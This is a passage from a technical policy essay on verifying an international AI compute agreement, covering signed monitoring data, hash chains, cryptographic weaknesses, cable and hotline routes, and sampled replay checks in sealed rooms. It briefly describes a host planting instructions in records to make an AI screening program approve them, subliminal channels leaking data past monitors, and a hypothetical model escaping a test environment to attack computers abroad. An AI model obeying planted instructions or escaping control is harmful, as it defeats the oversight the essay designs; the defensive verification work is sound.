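The host can also alter messages to remove hidden information. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposes an "active warden" who changes messages in transit as well as reading them. The sender proves its identity by answering random questions, and the warden mixes its own random numbers into the questions and answers. This destroys any hidden pattern, but the receiver's check still works. The coin-flip protocol in the Secure Gateway Device uses a similar idea.

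Desmedt's method takes several rounds of questions for each message. Its practical version convinces only the receiver during the exchange, so it leaves no evidence for a third party. He also described a version that produces lasting signatures, but he considered it less practical. Neither version stops a device from signalling through the timing of its messages, so timing needs a separate defence.

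### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because all 44 states listed in its annex must ratify it first. Its monitoring network already operates. The stations detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and collect radioactive particles and gases. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the treaty's organisation in Vienna, gives the network's planned size as 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. At the end of 2025, 293 of the stations had passed certification.

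Local operators, usually national institutions, run the stations, including those in Russia, China and the United States. In 2025 the CTBTO certified a new station in China and held a course for Russian operators at Dubna. Fifty of the 89 host states have signed agreements on access and upkeep, and 42 of those agreements are in force.

Equipment at the station signs the data as close to the sensor as practical. In one common design, described in Güralp's *CD1.1 User Manual*, a hardware module signs a hash of each block of readings with a secret key that stays inside the module. The data then travel in near real time to the International Data Centre in Vienna by satellite, mobile network, internet or land line. The network carries about 36 gigabytes a day. The Centre makes the raw data and its own analysis available to all 187 signatory states, so a government that doubts the analysis can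 redo it.

Signatures alone don't prove that data are genuine. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) also describe locked vaults with switches that report an intrusion, and comparison of each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. A host that fed one station false readings to hide an explosion would have to explain why stations in other countries had recorded it. Signatures also can't make a host send data, and several Russian stations went silent in August 2019. Gaps usually have more ordinary causes. The communications network was available 96.6 percent of the time in 2025, against a target of 99.5 percent, and CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to power cuts and maintenance at the stations.

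Every state also has to know that it holds the right public key for each station. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a certain station, but whoever issues certificates could vouch for a false key. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes how an unnamed international environmental monitoring organisation handled this for governments that distrust one another. A team at the site watches the equipment generate its key and sends in the public half under the team members' own signatures. Several officers at headquarters then have to approve the request before a certificate goes out.

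Many of the governments wanted the American standard DSA instead of RSA, because RSA can also encrypt messages and they worried about spreading encryption technology. But DSA, like ElGamal's scheme, uses a fresh random number in every signature, which leaves room for hidden messages.

The system worked. Crawford and Chadwick found that staff who understood it were satisfied with the security but unhappy about the extra work, while others thought the burden out of proportion to the benefit. At the time of writing, a quarter to a third of the sites had signatures. An AI agreement could involve thousands of taps, each with a key that somebody has to witness, certify and replace. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a three-day course in April 2026, is an example of the training this takes.

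### Chaining records from a data center

A data center can borrow the signed blocks and add a chain. The device computes each new hash from the latest record and the previous hash together:

*hash*ₙ = *H*(*record*ₙ, *hash*ₙ₋₁),

where *H* is the hash function. If anyone alters or removes a record, every later hash changes. A monitor that holds a single genuine hash can therefore check everything that came before it, even if the data arrive weeks late, on a drive in a diplomat's luggage or through a carrier that belongs to the other side.

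A satellite phone could handle the amount of data to send. With 250 bytes to a packet and 100 packets to a hash, the 200,000-chip data center's 600 gigabits a second produce three million hashes a second, or about eight terabytes of hashes a day. The device can shrink this by hashing the hashes in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one is left. Sending one such hash a second, with a 64-byte signature, comes to about eight megabytes a day. To challenge a record, the monitor names its position, and the host returns the record with the 22 neighbouring hashes that link it to the hash the monitor already has.

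Sandia's chain of signers also applies here. The monitor's device signs the combined hash, and the host computes the same hash from its own copy of the traffic and then signs too. After that, China can't claim that the United States fabricated the record, and the United States can't substitute a different one. If the host refuses to sign, the dispute surfaces within seconds, while both sides still have the evidence. A third state's device could also sign, so that other governments don't have to rely on either side's word.

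Some hosts may accept checks more readily if the results can't become public. Mukhortova and Afonin's *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data* discusses signatures that only chosen parties can verify, for use in test-ban inspections. One type can later be converted into an ordinary signature that anyone can check, which would let a monitor keep a finding private at first and publish it if talks fail.

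The monitor's signing device could still hide data in its signatures, a technique called a subliminal channel. If each signature has room for 256 hidden bits, or 32 bytes, and the device signs once a second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about a thousand years. A page of text would take a minute and a half, and an encryption key would fit in a single signature. Signing once an hour would increase the time for a page to about four days, but the monitor would then wait up to an hour for proof of each record. The host can also insist on a scheme with only one valid signature per message.

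An explosion shakes the ground in many places, so seismic stations in neighbouring countries can reveal false data about it. But a computation in a Guizhou data center leaves its full record only there, so no station elsewhere would reveal that a perfect hash chain came from a dummy rack.

### Algorithms that may not last as long as the treaty

The test-ban network adopted the DSA signature algorithm in 1999, with keys of up to 1,024 bits and the SHA-1 hash function. Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues report in *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software* that neither the key length nor the hash function was still considered secure enough two decades later. The organisation planned a gradual move to ECDSA, a version of DSA based on elliptic curves, and tested it at stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine in 2018. The manufacturer of the signing hardware had stopped making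 it, so the engineers also had to support a new device.

The margin shrank again in September 2026. The largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), engineers using AI coding agents raised the record to 862 bits and then to 896 by adapting existing open-source software to run on idle AI chips. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the later record, said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of such chips. The host of a big AI data center has those chips and also the strongest reason to forge a signature. DSA rests on a different mathematical problem, but similar methods attack it, so 1,024-bit DSA keys are a poor choice too.

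Results on lattices followed two months later. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind the main replacements for RSA and elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer would break. An internal Claude model at Anthropic found a fast quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, along with proofs that support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the American standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises moving to the new standards. NIST, the American standards agency, said on December 3 that it remained confident in them.

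A warning from the same week is harder to plan for because treaty designers can't tell from it which algorithm is affected. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) describes unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use, which British officials say are unrelated to the lattice work. American officials urged a faster switch to new algorithms but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

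| Part of the scheme | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signatures with 1,024-bit RSA or DSA keys | Unsafe against a state |
| Elliptic-curve signatures, such as ECDSA | The factoring records do not affect them; a large quantum computer would break them |
| Lattice signatures, such as the American standard ML-DSA | Not broken; attacks may improve |
| Hash chains and commitments | Neither the factoring records nor the lattice results affect them |

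Nobody can say which of these will fail next, so a treaty should use more than one kind. Simmons pointed out that the parties in Sandia's chain did not have to use the same algorithm. If the monitor signs with elliptic curves and the host with lattices, a forger has to break both. Algorithms can fail without warning. In the week after the conference where Simmons presented the subliminal channel, a mathematician broke one of the two schemes he had used to demonstrate it.

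The parties also need to agree in advance on how to replace an algorithm, because an update gives each side a chance to tamper with a device. Crawford and Chadwick describe a plan in which a station's old key signs the request for a new one. This works only while the old key is secure. An attacker who can forge its signatures can also introduce a new key, and witnesses then have to return to the site. The parties should therefore replace algorithms on a schedule, well before anyone expects them to be broken.

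Evidence must remain verifiable after the signing keys can no longer be trusted. Suppose a dispute in 2032 depends on a record from 2027, and the signature scheme failed in 2030. By 2032, anybody could produce a signed record dated 2027, but it would not fit the hash chain if both sides had exchanged and stored the chain's hashes in 2027. Such commitments are reliable only while the hash function is secure. If the function weakens as SHA-1 did, a host might prepare two records with the same hash, then run one and show the other. The parties would have to rehash the whole archive with a stronger function before that happened, so the host must keep the full records for as long as a dispute is possible.

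Moving to quantum-resistant signatures also reopens the subliminal channel. RSA can limit each message to one valid signature, but a quantum computer would break it, and the quantum-resistant ML-DSA lets the signer choose among many. ML-DSA does have a mode in which the key and the message determine the signature, but only someone with the secret key can confirm that a device used that mode. The compromise of 1972 could help by having the monitor's device take a new key each day and give the old one to the host, which would recompute the day's signatures and check for differences. Both sides would first have to exchange the day's last hash, because anyone with the old key could forge that day's signatures. This check would not prevent a leak, but it would give the host proof afterward.

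## Cables, satellites and hotlines between rivals

A signed record sent from Guizhou to Washington would probably start on the network of a Chinese state-owned carrier, cross the Pacific in a cable that several companies own jointly, and finish on an American carrier's network. Records from Virginia would make the same trip in reverse. Each owner along the way, and any government able to give that owner orders, can copy the messages, see when they pass, slow them down or drop them. The signatures and hash chain prevent any of them from changing a message without the monitor noticing.

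### What the owner of a link can do

Copying the traffic does the least harm. States have long tapped each other's cables. In the 1970s US Navy divers attached recorders to a Soviet naval cable in the Sea of Okhotsk, and Moscow found out only because a former American intelligence employee sold the secret in 1980. Someone who copied a stream of hashes would learn almost nothing. Verdicts are more sensitive, because a third state could learn of a failed check before either government announced it and leak the news at a bad moment. The device can encrypt its verdicts to prevent this, as long as the host also holds the key.

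The timing of messages reveals more than their content. If a device sends one hash for every gigabyte of traffic, anyone watching the link can count the hashes and see when the data center is busy. Devices can prevent this by sending messages of the same length on a fixed schedule, whatever the machines are doing. A carrier then also can't pick out the alarms and delay only those.

Delay hardly matters for hashes, but it can ruin any check that depends on timing. In the location check described earlier, a reply within ten milliseconds puts a chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. A carrier that held the reply for another 20 milliseconds would stretch that limit to 3,000 kilometres, so a chip that is in Guizhou could seem to be outside China. A third state that wanted the agreement to fail could delay replies to make a compliant host look guilty. Timed checks therefore need a trusted server near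 the chips.

A monitor's only protection against a cut cable is another route. The number of routes will depend partly on a long dispute over who builds and owns the cables.

### The fight over who builds the cables

SeaMeWe-6 is a cable of about 19,200 kilometres from Singapore to France, built for a group of telecom companies. Reuters reported in March 2023 that in early 2020 the group was close to giving the contract to HMN Tech, a Chinese company that was formerly Huawei's undersea cable business. HMN Tech had offered to build the cable for about $500 million, roughly a third less than the first bid from SubCom, its American rival. American diplomats then lobbied the companies, and a US government agency offered five of them training grants worth $3.8 million in all if they chose SubCom. The US government also warned that sanctions on HMN Tech were coming, which could have stopped the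 group from selling space on the cable to American technology companies. In December 2021 the Commerce Department restricted exports to HMN Tech, saying the company had sought American technology for China's military. SubCom won the contract two months later, for close to $600 million. China Telecom and China Mobile left the group, and Chinese carriers began planning a rival cable from Asia to Europe, to be built by HMN Tech.

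The United States has also turned against direct cables to Hong Kong. In June 2020 an interagency committee advised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecom regulator, to reject the Hong Kong branch of the Pacific Light cable. The committee feared that Beijing would collect Americans' data. Google and Facebook had backed the cable, and its builders had already laid most of it. The companies behind two other planned cables dropped their Hong Kong landings soon afterwards.

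In August 2025 the FCC rewrote its rules for cables that land in the United States. It now presumes it will refuse a licence to any applicant controlled by a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China and Russia. It also limits operators' ability to lease cable capacity to such companies, bans equipment on its list of security risks, and requires operators to have cyber and physical security plans. At the same time it asked for comments on further restrictions.

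The American case against Chinese cable owners and suppliers mostly concerns bulk traffic, which a hostile owner could copy and a hostile supplier might be able to disrupt. A signed hash is as hard to forge on a cable built by HMN Tech as on one built by SubCom, so a monitor could use either. But the dispute leaves fewer routes. In 2021 and 2022 the FCC revoked the authority of China Telecom's and China Unicom's American subsidiaries to provide services, so a Chinese monitor in Virginia would probably have to send its data home through an American carrier or one from a third country. The monitor would dislike that, but it would lose little if its data were signed.

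### Anchors, accidents and repairs

Cables often break by accident. The industry counts some 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide, and fishing gear and ships' anchors cause most of them. A repair can take a week or two if a ship is free and the weather is good. C-Lion1, between Finland and Germany, was working again about ten days after it broke in November 2024. Tonga waited five weeks for repairs after a volcanic eruption broke its international cable in January 2022. Three cables in the Red Sea, probably cut by the anchor of a sinking ship in February 2024, took months to repair, partly because crews needed permission from authorities in Yemen.

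Investigators often can't establish whether a cut was deliberate. The Chinese cargo ship *Yi Peng 3* passed over C-Lion1 and a second cable at about the time they failed, then sat at anchor between Denmark and Sweden for a month. China let Swedish, Finnish, German and Danish officials on board only to observe the Chinese investigators. The Swedish accident authority concluded in 2025 that it couldn't say whether the crew had dragged the anchor on purpose. When a cable between Latvia and Sweden broke in January 2025, Sweden detained a ship on suspicion of sabotage but decided within about a week that bad weather and poor seamanship were to blame.

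Punishment for cable damage is just as uncertain. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case against officers of the tanker *Eagle S*, finding that it had no jurisdiction because the damage lay outside Finland's territorial waters. But in November 2026 a Finnish court jailed a Russian captain, according to Euronews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain over Baltic Sea cable sabotage* (2026).

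According to *Cutting the Line* (Collins, 2026), the *Hong Tai 58*, a cargo ship registered in Togo with a Chinese crew, dropped anchor near a cable linking Taiwan to the Penghu Islands in February 2025 and ignored the coast guard's radio calls. The cable failed shortly afterwards. A Taiwanese court sentenced the captain to three years in prison for cutting it intentionally, but Chinese investigators later blamed Taiwanese smugglers who they said controlled the ship. Collins regards such cuts as a deliberate Chinese tactic disguised as accidents.

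Future attacks may leave even less evidence. Two unnamed Western officials told Reuters that Russian submersibles rehearsed near Svalbard in spring 2026 with a weapon meant to disable cables without leaving a trace (MarineLink, *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise*, 2026). British, Norwegian and American forces confronted the Russian vessels, which left without finishing the exercise. In *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (2026), Nikolich and Gallo start from the same episode and ask who would mend the cables in a war.

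A verification regime that depended on a particular cable would therefore stop several times a decade for reasons that nobody could prove. A backup radio link could keep it running. In February 2023, two ships cut both cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands within a week, and about 14,000 people had poor internet service for some 50 days. A microwave radio link worked throughout. It had far too little capacity for everyone's video calls, but it would have had plenty for a data center's hashes.

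### How little has to cross the border

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the numbers needed to work out how much room that is. Take a data center with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and assume that each token leaves in its own packet of about 200 bytes. The output is then

200,000 × 2,000 × 200 = 80 billion bytes a second,

or 640 gigabits a second. All of it stays with the host and its customers. What the monitor needs depends on how much traffic each 32-byte hash covers.

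| What crosses the border | Rate | Amount per day |
|---|---|---|
| All the traffic (for comparison) | 640 gigabits a second | 6.9 million gigabytes |
| One hash per packet | 102 gigabits a second | 1.1 million gigabytes |
| One hash per gigabyte | 20 kilobits a second | 221 megabytes |
| One summary hash a minute, with a 64-byte signature | 13 bits a second | 138 kilobytes |

Hashing every packet would be impractical because the hashes alone would fill a fast international link. Hashing a gigabyte at a time cuts the rate to that of a poor telephone line, but replay then takes much more computing. A gigabyte holds five million tokens from thousands of answers, so the replay computer would have to redo about 42 minutes of one chip's work to check a single hash. The paper mentions the extreme case of one hash for a whole month of traffic, which would take a month of computing to check.

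Hashing the hashes in pairs, as described earlier, removes this trade-off. Even if the device sends only one summary a day, the host can link any group of 100 packets to that summary with 39 neighbouring hashes, about 1,200 bytes. The host can give these hashes to the replay computer in the same building.

Challenges and verdicts add little data. If the monitor picks 3,200 answers a day, their positions take up about 26 kilobytes and the yes-or-no results take up 400 bytes. With a summary every minute, the data that must be sent in both directions totals less than 200 kilobytes a day, far less than one phone photo. This total hardly depends on the assumed traffic, because a summary hash is 32 bytes long whether it covers one gigabyte or a million gigabytes.

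### Satellites, couriers and reading on site

A signed summary needs 96 bytes, so the monitor has several substitutes for a cable. The Iridium satellite network, for example, accepts messages of up to 340 bytes from a handheld device.

A satellite link avoids the cable owners but still depends on the host state, which decides who may transmit from its territory and can jam signals it doesn't like. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, even an embassy needs the host government's consent to use a radio transmitter. The host will also hesitate to put a foreign antenna on a building it has carefully sealed against hidden radio signals. A sensible layout has a single fibre leaving the building, with a splitter that lets the host check every message. The line branches out to the antenna and the carriers only after the splitter, so adding a route doesn't add another exit for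 the host to watch.

The same convention bars the host from opening or detaining the diplomatic bag. For a host that fears theft, this is the worst way for data to leave, since a memory card in the bag can hold a whole model. An inspector could instead carry the data out on paper, which the host could read first. A day's summary and its signature come to 192 characters, so a year's worth would fit on about 25 sheets. Diplomatic routes can also close. In July 2020 China shut the American consulate in Chengdu, whose district included Guizhou, after Washington had closed the Chinese consulate in Houston.

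Inspectors could also leave the data on the device and read it on each visit. A year of summaries, one a minute, takes up only 50 megabytes.

Slower routes weaken a monitor's protection against a compromised device. The hash chain prevents changes only to records made before the last hash the monitor holds. If the host extracted the device's signing key, it could forge every later record.

| Route | Who can stop it | Records a host with a stolen key could rewrite |
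|---|---|---|
| Cable or satellite, one summary a minute | Host, carriers, satellite operator, any ship with an anchor | About a minute |
| Hash read out by telephone once a day | Host, carriers | A day |
| Courier once a month | Host, by refusing entry to the site | A month |
| Inspector reads the device every three months | Host, by refusing the visit | Three months |

The best arrangement probably combines a quick route, which keeps the window short on ordinary days, with a slow one that fills the gaps after a cut. The host could also publish a one-line summary each day in a newspaper in each capital, which would give every embassy a copy that no cable owner could quietly hold back. Surety, an American company that time-stamps documents, began printing a hash in the notices of the *New York Times* every week in 1995 so that nobody could later backdate a record.

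For inference, a monitor could avoid the disputed cables and lose little except speed. The rules for judging outages determine how much a delay should count and when a lost connection becomes a breach.

### The Moscow–Washington line

Since 1963, rival governments have kept channels open over routes that neither side controlled. Important messages took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, so Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. The main circuit ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The line has always carried text because its designers thought speech was easy to misunderstand.

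The two governments didn't trust the countries along the route or each other's ciphers, so they encrypted the messages with one-time tapes, strips of random characters that each side used once and then destroyed. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and delivered copies to the other through its embassy, so neither had to reveal how its other cipher machines worked. Parties to an AI agreement could deliver public keys for network taps in the same way.

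Accidents were the main threat to the Washington–Moscow hotline. A bulldozer cut the line near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer ploughed through it. A 1971 agreement added two satellite circuits, one through the international Intelsat system and one through the Soviet Union's Molniya satellites. Both were working by 1978, and the old land line stayed as a backup. Each side therefore had a route that the other couldn't switch off. The same idea applies when each side supplies its own verification device.

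Operators also tested the line every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones, with passages from literature and other harmless texts. This way they would notice a break within an hour or two rather than during a crisis. A summary hash sent every minute lets the parties detect a break automatically.

### Treaty notifications, and what stopped them

The hotline carries whatever leaders choose to write. Treaty work required more routine messages, so in 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centers began work in 1988. They are staffed around the clock and exchange messages in fixed formats over dedicated links. The messages have included notices of missile launches and the declarations that several arms control treaties require.

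New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, relied heavily on notifications. Each side had to tell the other when it moved, converted or destroyed missiles, launchers and bombers. By early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, or almost six a day. Each side could test the other's claims because every missile had its own identifying number and inspectors could visit a base at short notice to check what was there against the declarations. A commitment in a data center works in much the same way, except that Russia could have left a missile out of a declaration, while a tap on a cable records whatever passes.

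The notifications stopped even though the links still worked. Inspections had paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, and Russia stopped sending its data. The United States stopped sending its own notifications on June 1. But both governments said that year that they would keep announcing launches of long-range missiles, as a separate 1988 agreement required, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. The treaty expired in February 2026.

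The most useful precedent for an AI agreement isn't encouraging. Russia stopped sending data once it decided the treaty no longer served its interests, even though the links were well built and had worked reliably for more than a decade. The launch notices lasted longer because each government gained from sending them, whatever the other did.

### Lines that nobody answers

China and the United States have had direct lines between their leaders since 1998 and between their defense ministries since 2008, but these have worked poorly in crises. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to get a senior Chinese official to take his calls. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the line had rung for hours in an empty room. Beijing cut off several military talks in August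 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China's defense minister declined a call in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two presidents agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023.

The equipment wasn't at fault in any of these cases. Chinese officers tend not to speak before the Party leadership has settled on a position. Some Chinese officials also argue that crisis lines are like seat belts for a reckless driver, because they make it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast. That is a serious argument from Beijing's point of view, and better telephones wouldn't address it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed at the September 2026 summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, but the Chinese statement gave few details.

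A verification channel should not depend on someone choosing to pick up the phone. A device can send a message every minute without anyone approving each one, so the messages would stop only because of a deliberate act or a fault, and the other party would notice the gap in either case.

### The AI incident channel

The newest line between the United States and China is a proposed channel for AI incidents. Scott Bessent proposed it to Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on September 20, 2026, five days before the summit ended. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent described the channel as a way to communicate and nothing like a treaty. The American side kept chip export controls, the topic Beijing most wanted to discuss, out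 of the talks.

Both governments announced the channel after the summit, and neither has said much about it since. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave it one sentence in *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what a notification would contain. In a speech on November 10, Bessent listed the channel beside plans to exchange good practice on testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

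Staffing may be the harder of the two questions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both the United States and China, the people who understand advanced models are not the ones with authority. In Washington, most of the expertise is in a small Commerce Department center that has no power over model releases, while security agencies with more power weren't built to test models. Beijing also has no evaluator with clear authority. The two governments held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it didn't continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the dialogue being run by generalist diplomats, and concludes that leaders' backing can create a channel but not a lasting process unless a bureaucracy supports it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for Washington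 and Beijing to start talking routinely before they need to.

Even a well-staffed alert line couldn't do the job of a verification channel, because the government that had the incident decides whether to report it, when, and in what words. Suppose Beijing reported that a model in Guizhou had broken out of a test environment and attacked computers abroad. Washington could act on the warning but couldn't check it, and if no warning came, it couldn't tell whether an accident had been concealed. A verification channel has to produce evidence that the host would sometimes prefer not to send, so it runs continuously and its messages refer to records that the host can't rewrite.

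| | Alert line | Verification channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a message | An official who decides to send one | A device on a fixed schedule |
| What it contains | An account of an event, in words | Hashes, alarms and verdicts |
| Why the receiver believes it | The sender has a reason to be truthful | Signatures, earlier commitments and replay |
| What silence means | Perhaps nothing has happened | A fault, a cut or a refusal |
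| What it needs first | Staff on both sides and an agreed list of incidents | Equipment inside the other side's data centers |

An alert line is therefore possible now, but nobody has built the equipment for a verification channel. An alert line is also easier for governments to accept, because a state that has lost control of an AI system usually gains by making clear that it wasn't launching an attack. Launch notices outlived New START for the same reason.

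If the host had already committed to its records, an alert sent over the hotline could name the hours in question, and the replay computer could later confirm what the model had done. The hotline could also be a backup route for the monitor. Operators on the Moscow line sent passages of literature to test it. Operators in Washington and Beijing could instead read each other the day's 64-character summary hash from each data center. That would create the daily routine that Kelly and colleagues want, and give each government a copy of the other's commitments that no carrier or cable owner had handled.

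## Checking the records without seeing the secrets

Once a hash from Guizhou reaches Washington, the monitor can prove that a record exists but knows nothing about its contents. To learn whether the data center followed the rules, somebody has to open a few of the records, which contain customers' messages. Replaying them also requires the model itself, which the host most wants to protect. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes the fullest procedure for this check, but nobody has yet run it from start to finish.

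### One challenge, step by step

The monitor first picks hashes from the list it received. The tap groups packets without regard to where each answer starts or ends, so a single hash rarely covers exactly one answer. The host therefore keeps a *manifest*, a list that matches runs of hashes with their contents. It can give the monitor a public version with coarse labels, such as "prompt completion" or "file download", and keep a detailed version for the check. The labels let the monitor aim some challenges at answers instead of software updates. A host could file a forbidden job under a dull label, so the monitor should also pick some hashes without looking at the labels.

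The challenge enters the building through a fibre that carries light one way only. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. The host watches the fibre through splitters and would see any light coming back.

The fibre leads to a sealed room, which might need only three racks of computers. The room holds at least three clusters, including one that the host trusts, one that the monitor trusts and one from a third party. They should have different hardware, software and suppliers, because a flaw common to all of them would defeat the comparison. The host then supplies the records that match the challenged hashes, along with the manifest entries and the details needed for exact replay, such as software versions and batch sizes. Splitters send the same data to every cluster.

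Each cluster then works alone to hash the records, compare the results with the monitor's list, and reassemble the packets into a question and an answer. Next it has to run the model on the question, which takes powerful chips that nobody can fully inspect. In the working draft, a very simple computer, which its owner can check completely, passes the question to the powerful chips but withholds the recorded answer, so a corrupted chip can't pass the test by copying it. A Chinese monitor in Virginia might not need American chips to run the model, because ordinary processors can imitate how Nvidia's chips round numbers.

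Two slightly different models can give the same short answer, so for a stricter test the host can also record a hash of the model's internal numbers at the last layer and last token. Those numbers depend on everything the model calculated before them, so Cankaya treats the hash as a fingerprint of the whole computation.

Finally, the clusters judge whether the work was allowed. Looking up a model on the approved list is mechanical, but deciding whether a text belongs to a secret influence campaign takes judgment. The draft would give this job to AI programs that read the records. One protocol cited in the draft limits such a program to four answers (true, false, unsure and error), so each answer reveals at most two bits. The host may have written the text, though, and could plant instructions in it telling the program to approve. But the monitor can screen the same records again years later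 with better software, which the host would have had to anticipate when writing the instructions.

If the clusters reach the same verdict, they send it out through a splitter that shows both sides the message. If they found no problem, the message can list the hashes they checked. Otherwise, it identifies the suspicious records by their hashes, without any of their content.

### When something does not match

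The clearest failure is a record that the host can't produce, or one whose hash differs from the hash the monitor holds. The draft counts either as failing the challenge outright. The host can't blame the tap, because it checked every hash against its own copy of the traffic when the tap sent the hash. It could blame a broken disk, but it can keep two copies of each record, and disks don't fail more often on the records a monitor happens to choose.

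A replay that gives a different answer is harder to interpret. The host may have misreported the details of the run or done different work from what it claimed, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. The clusters can narrow down the cause by replaying the run with different details. If the host reported a batch of 32 requests but the digits match only with a batch of 33, the host left out a request, by accident or on purpose. If no plausible setting reproduces the answer, the monitor has stronger grounds to suspect a different model.

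If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation starts. Releasing the monitor's version could give a corrupt machine a way to send out secrets, and releasing the host's version would let the host decide its own verdict. The third cluster's output may help identify which machine is wrong, but the draft requires all three to agree because a majority vote would let the third party decide the outcome by siding with one of the rivals. The parties also need the limit on deliberate faults described earlier, since each fault can leak a little information.

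### How many checks are enough

The monitor can't replay everything. The draft's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips, answers about 17 billion requests a day. Suppose a share *p* of them is forbidden. One random check misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* checks all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one forbidden request is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If one request in a thousand is forbidden and the monitor makes 3,200 checks, the chance that all of them miss is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4 percent, so the monitor has about a 96 percent chance of catching the host. This probability doesn't depend on the size of the site, for the same reason that a pollster needs about as many interviews in Norway as in India.

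| Checks, all of them clean | Forbidden share ruled out with 95 percent confidence | That share of a 200,000-chip data center |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 2.95% | 5,900 chips |
| 300 | above 0.99% | about 2,000 chips |
| 1,000 | above 0.30% | 600 chips |
| 3,000 | above 0.10% | 200 chips |
| 10,000 | above 0.03% | 60 chips |

The same hidden share could still do more harm when there are more chips in total. At the rate used earlier, 200 H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about five months. But after a month at 3,200 a day, the monitor has made 96,000 checks, enough to catch six chips' worth of steady cheating with a probability of about 95 percent.

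Short bursts are harder to catch. A host that sent 1.7 million propaganda messages in one day, 0.01 percent of its traffic, would have a 73 percent chance of escaping that day's checks. A single answer, such as instructions for making a pathogen, has about one chance in five million of being in the sample. Random sampling therefore suits rules about what a data center does in bulk. A rule against individual dangerous answers needs a filter that checks answers before they go out.

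The formula also assumes that the clusters recognise every forbidden record they check. If they recognise only half of them, 3,200 checks catch a host cheating on one request in a thousand only 80 percent of the time, and the monitor needs twice as many checks to get back to 96 percent. False alarms are also a problem. If the screening program wrongly flags one honest record in a thousand, an honest host gets about three alarms a day, as many as a host cheating on one request in a thousand would get from a program that made no errors.

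The monitor also has to choose its sample carefully. If the host put its forbidden work into answers 100 times as long as normal, those answers could take up about 9 percent of the computing while making up only one answer in a thousand, so a monitor that picked answers at random could easily miss them. Picking hashes at random instead largely fixes this, because a long answer fills more hashes and comes up more often.

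Making more checks is practical. With ten times as many, the monitor would have the same 96 percent chance of catching cheating on one request in 10,000. Even in Cankaya's heaviest case, 32,000 sequences of 100,000 tokens each, replay would need about 275 server processors, or at least ten times as many if they imitate the rounding exactly.

### Where to put the sealed room

A day's 3,200 sampled answers, with their questions and packaging, come to about five gigabytes. The model might take up a terabyte, and the room needs a new copy after every update, so choosing a location mostly means deciding where the weights go.

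| Location | What the host must let out of its data center | Who could seize or shut the room | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside each data center | Verdicts | The host | Many rooms, each of which could leak to the monitor |
| One shared center under joint inspection | Encrypted weights, code and customers' data, plus verdicts | The state where it stands | Every host's secrets in one building |
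| A third country | The same, across a border | The third state | A third government's police, power company and spies |

The draft puts the room inside the data center by default, so that no confidential data leaves the site, even in encrypted form. It would guard the room more strictly than the rest of the data center. Hidden signals of up to a few thousand bits a second are tolerable from the ordinary servers, but the monitor's machines in the room handle the weights themselves, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. With hundreds of data centers, hundreds of rooms would have to meet that standard. Fewer rooms would be easier to guard, but the hosts would then need a safe way to send their data there, and the draft leaves the authorities to decide what they would accept.

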